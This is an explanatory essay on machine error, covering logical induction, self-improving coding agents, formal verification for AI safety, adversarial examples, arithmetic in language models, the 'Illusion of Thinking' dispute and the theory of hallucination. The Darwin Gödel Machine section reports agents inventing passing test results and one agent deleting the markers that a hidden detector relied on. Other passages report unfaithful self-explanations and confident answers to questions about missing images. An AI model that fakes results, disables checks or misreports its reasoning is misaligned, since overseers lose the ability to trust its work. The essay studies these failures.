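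Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other desirable properties from this single condition. A logical inductor's probabilities reflect patterns among statements before it can prove them, and it comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the trust consists of high probabilities rather than a proof of its own soundness.

Logical induction's guarantee applies only in the long run. Traders betting against the reasoner may still make any finite profit, so it could set absurd prices for a billion days and still qualify as a logical inductor. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. A logical inductor makes errors of conclusion and gradually corrects them, and the guarantee does not show that any particular answer is right.

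MIRI later moved away from this programme, though nobody had refuted it. In about 2017 it began to put more effort into unpublished research, and in 2020 it reported disappointing progress. In January 2024 it announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication, because it thought technical research on aligning AI with human goals was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. The leading AI systems had also become large neural networks, which did not reason from explicit axioms, so it was unclear how theorems about idealised agents applied to them.

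### From proof to testing

Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's aim but replaced proof with experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one AI programming agent, consisting of a language model and some code that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats a loop:

1. It selects an agent from an archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent looks at records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
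3. The system tests the new version on 10 tasks. If the version can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best performers go on to a total of 200.
4. Any version that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came from better ways of using the same language model, such as more precise tools for editing files and a procedure that made several attempts and picked the best.

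The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would not have found it. The improvements also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

But some of the agents' evidence was false. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped to develop the system, reported in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the language model sometimes wrote out a command to test its code without running it, then made up results showing that every test had passed. The invented results became part of the record the agent was working from, and it went on as though its changes had passed.

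The developers asked the system to solve this problem. The agent's own code added special markers to the record whenever it used a tool, and the developers told the agent not to change them. They also wrote a program, hidden from the agent, that used the markers to detect faked results. A perfect score was 2. One agent scored 1.67 honestly, partly by using a check that removed reports of tools it had not used. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but it had disobeyed the instructions and deleted the code that added the markers, so the program detected no faked results. The developers discovered this by reading the changes to the agent's code. A proof would not have caught it, because the agent did achieve a perfect score by the developers' formula, and the formula was a bad specification of what they wanted.

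Later systems have scored higher. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7 per cent for that system on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3 per cent for a more recent one. The two systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which method of self-improvement is better. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that a higher overall score doesn't show whether any particular change addressed the failure that prompted it.

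The original system could not change the procedure that decided what an agent should try to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made most of that procedure editable. Agents that had practised reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots developed methods, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, that also helped them produce better agents for grading mathematics. The language models and the tests remained fixed, and the researchers did not claim to have shown that self-improvement would speed up or continue indefinitely.

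All these systems need an automatic way to judge changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no program can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose a checking program, V, always either accepts or rejects a change. Suppose also that a version of an AI is good if it prints 1, and that the current version prints 0. Somebody can write a new version, q, that contains a copy of V and runs it on q itself. It then prints 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects q, so V either accepts a change that is not an improvement or rejects one that is.

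This is close to Turing's argument about the machine that cannot answer every question, and the remedy has a similar drawback. A checker can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting every change it cannot verify, but it will then reject some good ones. Most changes to real software are not designed to defeat a particular checker, but the Darwin Gödel Machine found one that did, though nobody had asked it to.

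Moser and colleagues also showed that a checker can be right every time if it judges only what a program does within a fixed time and has a limited list of candidates to try. But then its guarantee covers only the limited score, not the quality people care about. They constructed a series of changes in which the score rose at every step while true quality fell. For instance, an AI might learn to answer one more test question at each step while forgetting how to answer two questions not on the test.

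Statistics offers a compromise between proof and ordinary testing. Xuening Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a "statistical Gödel machine" that accepts a change only when tests show, at a chosen level of confidence, that it is better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) addresses the same problem. A designer can limit the total risk by setting an error budget. For example, if the allowed chance of error is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 1.25 per cent for the second, and halves each time after that, the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

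This takes a lot of testing. A simple and rather cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of tasks on which to compare two versions:

n = 2 ln(1/α) ÷ d²

Here α is the permitted chance of error and d is the observed difference in the share of tasks solved. If a new version solves five percentage points more of the tasks, the first test needs about 2,950 tasks and the tenth needs about 7,900. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200. Better methods need fewer, but with any method the result applies only to tasks like those in the test.

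### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems should run only on hardware and software that people could prove met safety requirements. An AI would write most of the code and find the proofs. As in Yudkowsky's idea, a simple checker would test each proof, which could protect people from the mistakes, or even the bad intentions, of the AI that found it. The plan needs a reliable checker and a good specification, but the AI itself can be fallible.

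In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how this might work for neural networks, whose methods are usually hard to understand. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code would add any numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) later tried the method on 62 simple tasks and succeeded with 32. Most tasks people give chatbots, unlike addition, have no precise definition. Tegmark nevertheless argued that it should be illegal to build human-level AI without quantitative safety limits, as it is illegal to sell medicines without them.

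David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The plan combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a measurable degree of assurance. They argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded a £59 million programme along these lines, which Dalrymple led.

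For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the model would describe how insulin and food affect blood sugar, and the specification might forbid blood sugar from falling below a certain level. The verifier might then prove that, according to the model, the chance of blood sugar falling that low in a year is below one in a million. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is seriously wrong about some patients, the proof shows only that the total risk is below 1.0001 per cent. Proving a bound ten times lower would hardly change that figure.

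Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of rules for a proof to start from. Even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the present state of the world would be very hard. He wrote that engineers had understood these limits for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates of verified AI had mostly dismissed them.

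Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic, agreed in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would require working out in detail how molecules affect the human body, a task he compared to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supported using AI to write verified software, but denied that this could replace other work on AI safety. He expected developers who restricted themselves to verified tools to be unable to compete with those who built general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that systems with guarantees could remain competitive.

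In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers do not need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This is a good answer to theorems like Moser's, which are about all possible programs. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Omohundro's reply answers part of this argument too, since a designer can avoid the hard cases. It does not help with the human body, which nobody can redesign to make it easier to verify. Another commenter, who strongly favoured code that comes with its own proof, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

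Narrower guarantees are easier to prove. It may be possible to prove that an AI cannot open a lock without a valid digital key, for instance, even if nobody can prove that it will never harm anyone. The first claim is about software and cryptography, while the second depends on what counts as harm and on everything the AI might cause. Even with the narrower proof, the AI could open the lock if somebody gave it a key.

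A program that has been proved correct could also fail because of the hardware. In 2014 researchers showed that rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of a computer's memory could change data in neighbouring rows, and others soon used this to take control of computers. A proof about a program normally assumes that data stay the same until the program changes them. Engineers can extend the proof to the chip's design, and can now prove within hours that a division circuit of the kind that failed in the Pentium is correct. They still use random tests for whole chips, and a proof about a design can't rule out a defect in a particular chip.

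Omohundro had looked forward to AI that could prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" for safety and other applications. AI has since gone well past that level, which makes verified software much easier to produce. But Dickson's main objections concerned the models and data that proofs start from, not the difficulty of finding proofs. By late 2026 no developer had published a proof that a general-purpose AI system would act safely in the physical world.

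## What changed when machines began to learn from data?

Engineers eventually traced the Therac-25's mistake to the timing of a program and the Pentium's to five cells of a table. A machine that learns from data can be wrong even though nobody gave it a wrong instruction, and its mistakes may not be traceable to one place. Its makers choose a general design and a way to score its answers, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the score improves.

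### Rules and fitted numbers

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, is the classic *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from human experts. It used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was that if an organism is gram-positive and round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that it is a streptococcus. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could ask how MYCIN had reached it and get a list of the rules it had used. A specialist could then find the wrong rule and rewrite it.

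Expert systems were fallible too, and the 0.7 was only an expert's estimate. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatment choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Large rule sets were also hard to maintain, because changing one rule could affect what many others did. But people could read each rule and disagree with it.

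A *neural network* consists of simple units that multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the results and pass on a signal that depends on the total. During training, a program shows the network an example, measures how wrong its answer is (the loss, L) and changes each weight w slightly:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the loss rises twice as fast as w and η is 0.01, the program lowers w by 0.02. It repeats this for every weight, over many examples.

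Even a small network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as input and two layers of 100 units, has 89,610 of these fitted numbers. If it reads a 4 as a 9, the mistake comes from thousands of them acting together. An engineer could adjust some of them to correct that answer, but might make other answers wrong. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes the strategies that the company's much larger models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

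### Error as a rate

Developers usually keep some examples out of training for testing. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported results for a digit-reading network of the size just described. The network made no errors on its training images and misread 1.64 per cent of the test images, which is 164 mistakes on the standard test of 10,000 images. Allowing for chance in the choice of test images, the true error rate is probably between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent.

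A figure like this is often more useful than a vague assurance that a program works. But it is an average, so it does not identify which images the network will misread, and it applies only to images like those in the test. A formal proof would avoid both problems, but proving that a network always recognises a 4 would require a precise specification of which images are 4s, and nobody can write one.

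*Distribution shift* occurs when the cases a system handles in use differ systematically from those in its training and test data. It can expose shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as rules that work on the usual tests but fail under other conditions. The paper describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others.

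A rule like this can score well without using any medical information. Suppose that 30 per cent of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and 1 per cent of another's do, and that each hospital supplies half the data. A program that can tell only which hospital a scan came from is shown pairs of scans, one with pneumonia and one without, and must pick the one with pneumonia. If it picks the scan from the first hospital, and guesses when both come from the same hospital, it will be right about 78 per cent of the time. Testing it on more scans from the same two hospitals would only confirm that figure.

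Geirhos and colleagues warned that more data alone would not remove shortcuts, because large data sets have systematic biases too. Broader training has helped. CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images, lost much less accuracy than earlier networks on unusual kinds of picture. But in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft found that leading models could often answer questions about medical images correctly without the images.

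### Pictures that become ostriches

Szegedy and colleagues also discovered that networks could fail on pictures that looked perfectly normal. They started with an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l

Here f(x) is the label that the network gives to x. Researchers altered images slightly so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time with about 60 million weights, labeled a school bus and various other things as ostriches. The changes averaged less than two of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image, so people could hardly see them. Such images are called *adversarial examples*.

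Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51 per cent right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although the changes to them were much smaller.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the way networks add up their inputs. A unit might have 150,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every input by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 150,000 × 0.007 × 0.01, or 10.5. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.03.

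Parnas had warned that a program's response to one input may reveal little about its response to a nearby one, and adversarial examples show that the same is true of networks. They also limit the value of voting, because separately trained networks can share mistakes, though less completely than identical copies do. In one of Szegedy's tests, images designed to fool one digit-reading network also fooled a smaller network about a fifth of the time, even though the smaller network had made no errors on the original images.

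Training on adversarial examples makes networks harder to fool, but nobody has found a complete defence. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a record 74 per cent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small pictures. The best networks classify the same pictures almost perfectly when they are not under attack. Language models have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against malicious text and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

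### Computers that could not multiply

The critics whom Turing answered in 1950 expected an interrogator to recognise a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. In early 2023, mistakes in arithmetic could often have given ChatGPT away. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 55 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 59 per cent.

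A computer that runs such a model is still excellent at arithmetic. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each *token*, a word or fragment of text that may be a few digits long. The hardware does these correctly, apart from rounding. But they are used to calculate which token is likely to come next, and a sum in the user's question is only part of the text. When the model gets the sum wrong, the machine has made what Turing called an error of conclusion, without any error of functioning.

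Dziri and colleagues then trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out working did not solve this. Nor did continuing to train it long after its scores had stopped improving, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. A person who has learned long multiplication can apply the same steps to longer numbers, though with more chances to make a mistake. The researchers concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of a problem to pieces they had seen in training. That was a reasonable interpretation of the evidence in 2023, though later work has suggested other causes.

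Newer models have improved but not become exact. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 additions at each length from one digit to 100 and told them to write just the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the errors in all of them:

- In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three.
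- In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors seemed to occur independently, so a sum with n such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an error in each.

The witness in Turing's sample dialogue also failed to carry a 1 from the tens column to the hundreds, which would explain why its answer was 100 too small.

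When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and its errors almost disappeared. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result. Models can also do better by writing out their working, but this is slow. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

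In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day wrote that commercial models had become better at arithmetic and often used other software for large calculations, but still made mistakes. They ran their own experiments on small models that anyone can download. One of these, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56 per cent of nearly 17,000 multiplications right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 per cent. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still odd or even as it should have been 93 per cent of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. These errors differ from the ones people make when they forget a step in long multiplication.

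### How Claude added 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published research on how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model from parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which parts influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing or activating the corresponding signals in the real model. They found two calculations running side by side:

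1. One estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrived at about 92.
2. The other dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. The model then combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Nobody had programmed this method, and it works only if the estimate is close enough. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead. The part that handles last digits also appeared in unrelated tasks, such as working out the year a journal's thirty-sixth volume was published.

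When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The most likely reason is that it had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but had learned to add separately, by being trained to predict the right number. Its explanation would help a child learn addition, but it didn't describe how Claude had reached the answer. MYCIN's explanations could be incomplete, but they listed rules that the program had used.

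The finding concerns one kind of sum in one model, and the researchers reported that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People also give false accounts of their own mental processes, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. But engineers who want to correct a machine's mistakes can't rely on asking it what went wrong.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer provide better evidence of how they reached the answer, because the written steps can influence it. But the steps can also leave things out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

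### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple tested such models, known as reasoning models, on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

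Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave each language model 25 attempts at every size of puzzle. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure made no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that carry over to harder problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, agreed in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

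The most widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began partly as a joke. Alex Lawsen had the model Claude Opus write most of it, and *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying that it was meant as obvious satire. But the reply was plainly right about another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. Some of the larger versions have no solution, and Apple had counted every failure to solve them against the models.

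Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. In one replication, a model stopped partway, with a note that continuing would make the answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

At least three things could explain the collapse, and more than one may be true. The test may have been unfair, the models may have been unable to reason their way to a solution, or they may have had the right procedure but made errors carrying it out.

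The unfair test explains only part of the result. Apple's researchers dropped the impossible river crossings from a revised version of their paper, and pointed out that the models were already failing with three pairs of people, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Lack of space doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens left room for about 12 disks. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal or mistaken move after about 40 of the 255 moves, so they had usually gone wrong long before they would have run out of room. For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers in Spain repeated Apple's main experiments. According to The Decoder, they largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed its conclusions.

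Slips in execution explain the Tower of Hanoi results better. They would account for Apple's finding that giving models the correct procedure did not help, since the models apparently knew it already. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution on its own, with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. In the first set of models they tested, most almost always got the first step right, but even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 rounds when it had to answer directly.

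If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If errors at each step are independent, raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the length of task it has an even chance of completing from about 69 steps to about 693. In practice the errors were not independent, because models that answered directly made more mistakes when their earlier answers in the conversation were wrong. Reasoning models did not show this effect.

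Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, showed how slips could look like a sudden collapse. In their account, a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant parts of the text, these small errors build up as the task gets longer, and the model picks a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, the chance of completing a task of length c correctly is

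accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. The noise and the method are the same throughout, but someone who looked only at the results might think the model had stopped reasoning somewhere around length 100.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, including those for multiplication and for a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt supplied the procedure. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition, but it did when they made the model follow a fixed method. The good fit shows that nobody can infer a failure of reasoning from the shape of the curve alone. It does not prove that the proposed cause is right, since other causes could produce a similar curve.

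Some of Apple's evidence still points to weak reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in the river crossing puzzle, too soon for small slips to have built up. Apple's researchers suspected that the web contains few worked examples of the river crossing. If so, the models relied on familiar patterns more than a good reasoner would, as Dziri and colleagues had argued about multiplication. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) adds that models still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi when they could make one move at a time and see the result.

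Later systems went much further, so the collapse was not a fixed limit of the technology. In Sinha's running-total task, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring more than a million moves by splitting it into single steps and checking each one.

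Apple's researchers rejected the suggestion that they should have let the models write programs. They compared it to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The comparison is fair if the aim is to study what a model can do unaided. But a model that writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi has also shown some understanding of the puzzle. Most people would make a mistake if they wrote out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and nobody would conclude that they didn't know how to solve it.

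## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Language models also make mistakes on questions that need no long chain of reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. False statements like these that a language model presents as fact are called *hallucinations*. In Turing's terms they are errors of conclusion, since the machine was working as designed.

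### Predicting the next word

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. Given the beginning of a text, the base model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the penalty for each token is

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

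Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sydney" 6 per cent. The loss is 0.11 if the writer put "Canberra" and 2.81 if the writer mistakenly put "Sydney", in which case training adjusts the weights to make "Sydney" more likely next time. The formula contains nothing about which city is the capital, so the model comes to favour Canberra only because most writers get it right.

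Language models learn fluency from text much more easily than they learn facts. Millions of sentences have a date after the words "was born on", so a model gets plenty of practice at putting one there, but the date for a particular person may appear in only one sentence, or in none. The model will still produce a date, because that is what comes next in such sentences. It will also state the date flatly, because it imitates biographies, whose writers rarely say that they don't know. The tone is the same whether the model gave the date a probability of 99 per cent or less than 1 per cent.

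Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the whole range of text that people write. They do not blame producing words one at a time, which people also do when they speak. A system that produced entire documents at once would have the same problem.

### Why accurate training data would not be enough

Some hallucinations repeat human mistakes in the training data, such as conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues showed that a well-trained base model would make errors even if everything in its training data were true. Their proof compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

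Suppose there is a set V of valid statements and a much larger set E of plausible false ones. A judge takes a test in which half the statements come from the training data, and are therefore valid, and half are random picks from E. The base model can serve as the judge, by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

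1. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so when the model writes, it produces these falsehoods at least a fraction *a* of the time.
2. Suppose the judge also rejects a fraction *b* of the valid statements. If the model is well calibrated, about a fraction *b* of what it writes will consist of statements that the judge would reject.
3. Valid statements can make up only a little of that, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. Nearly all the rest is false.
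4. The model therefore produces falsehoods at a rate of at least about *a* + *b*. The judge's error rate on the test is only half of that, (*a* + *b*)/2, because half the statements are of each kind.

The exact result is

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the judge's threshold. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

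One example is the birthday of somebody who never appears in the training data. Of the 365 possible dates (ignoring leap years), one is right and 364 are wrong. If the model gives each date the same probability, 1/365, the judge rejects them all because 1/365 is below 1/364. The judge is then right about every false date and wrong about the true one, for an error rate of one half. The formula therefore gives a rate of false output of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent. A model that picked dates at random would be wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7 per cent.

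In this example the model is perfectly calibrated and nearly always wrong. Its probabilities accurately reflect its lack of information, but the program that turns them into text picks a date anyway. Calibration protects readers from falsehoods only if the system holds back answers when its confidence is low.

A model has more of these gaps when more facts are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised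 the facts that appear once and get them right, but their share indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data.

Correction terms lower this bound from 20 per cent to about 18 for a well-calibrated model trained on 100 million examples about birthdays. The bound applies only to facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in their training data.

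Other errors have different causes, and better models can avoid them. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, defined facts oddly. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it treated a statement as a fact if it could appear in the kind of document the model was trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true. The 2025 version avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors and assuming that the training data contain only valid ones, but it still doesn't explain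 how anyone would tell the two apart.

### What "I don't know" is worth

After building a base model, developers train it further to be useful and to avoid falsehoods. This removes many common misconceptions, but it can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterward.

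Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers score their tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 60 of them and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, while the model that guesses scores 70 on average and ranks higher, even though it also gives an average of 30 false answers.

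The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a number such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the average score from answering is

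p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering at 60 per cent confidence then scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and answering at 80 per cent scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At exactly 75 per cent, the average score is zero. On the 100-question test, the cautious model would still score 60, while the guesser would drop from 70 to −20.

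Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, used similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues wanted such penalties in the main benchmarks because developers could ignore a separate hallucination test and keep competing on the main ones.

The scheme works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Some evidence suggests it can be, since researchers have used signals inside a model to predict whether its answers are true. The claim that marking schemes cause hallucinations to persist is plausible, but it rests on a logical argument and the survey of benchmarks, not on an experiment in which different marking made a model more honest. Poor marking can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 had been told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew.

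The incentive does fit other cases of bluffing. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. Its o3 model still answered 86.7 per cent of the time. Hetzscholdt argues that developers tolerate this because users notice and criticise a refusal, while an invented answer looks like success.

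### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can be right about everything. The proof uses a formal world in which a function *f* gives the correct answer to every question. Both *f* and the model are *computable*, meaning that a computer program could work out their answers. The model hallucinates whenever its answer differs from *f*'s.

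The proof extends Turing's argument about machines that answer questions about other machines. Given a list of models, it defines *f* so that its answer differs from the first model's on the first question, the second model's on the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one question.

The theorem holds for any architecture and any training data, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from it that models need outside aids such as search. But a model with a fixed database attached is also computable, so the theorem applies to the pair. Search helps in practice because it supplies facts the model lacks, which has nothing to do with this proof.

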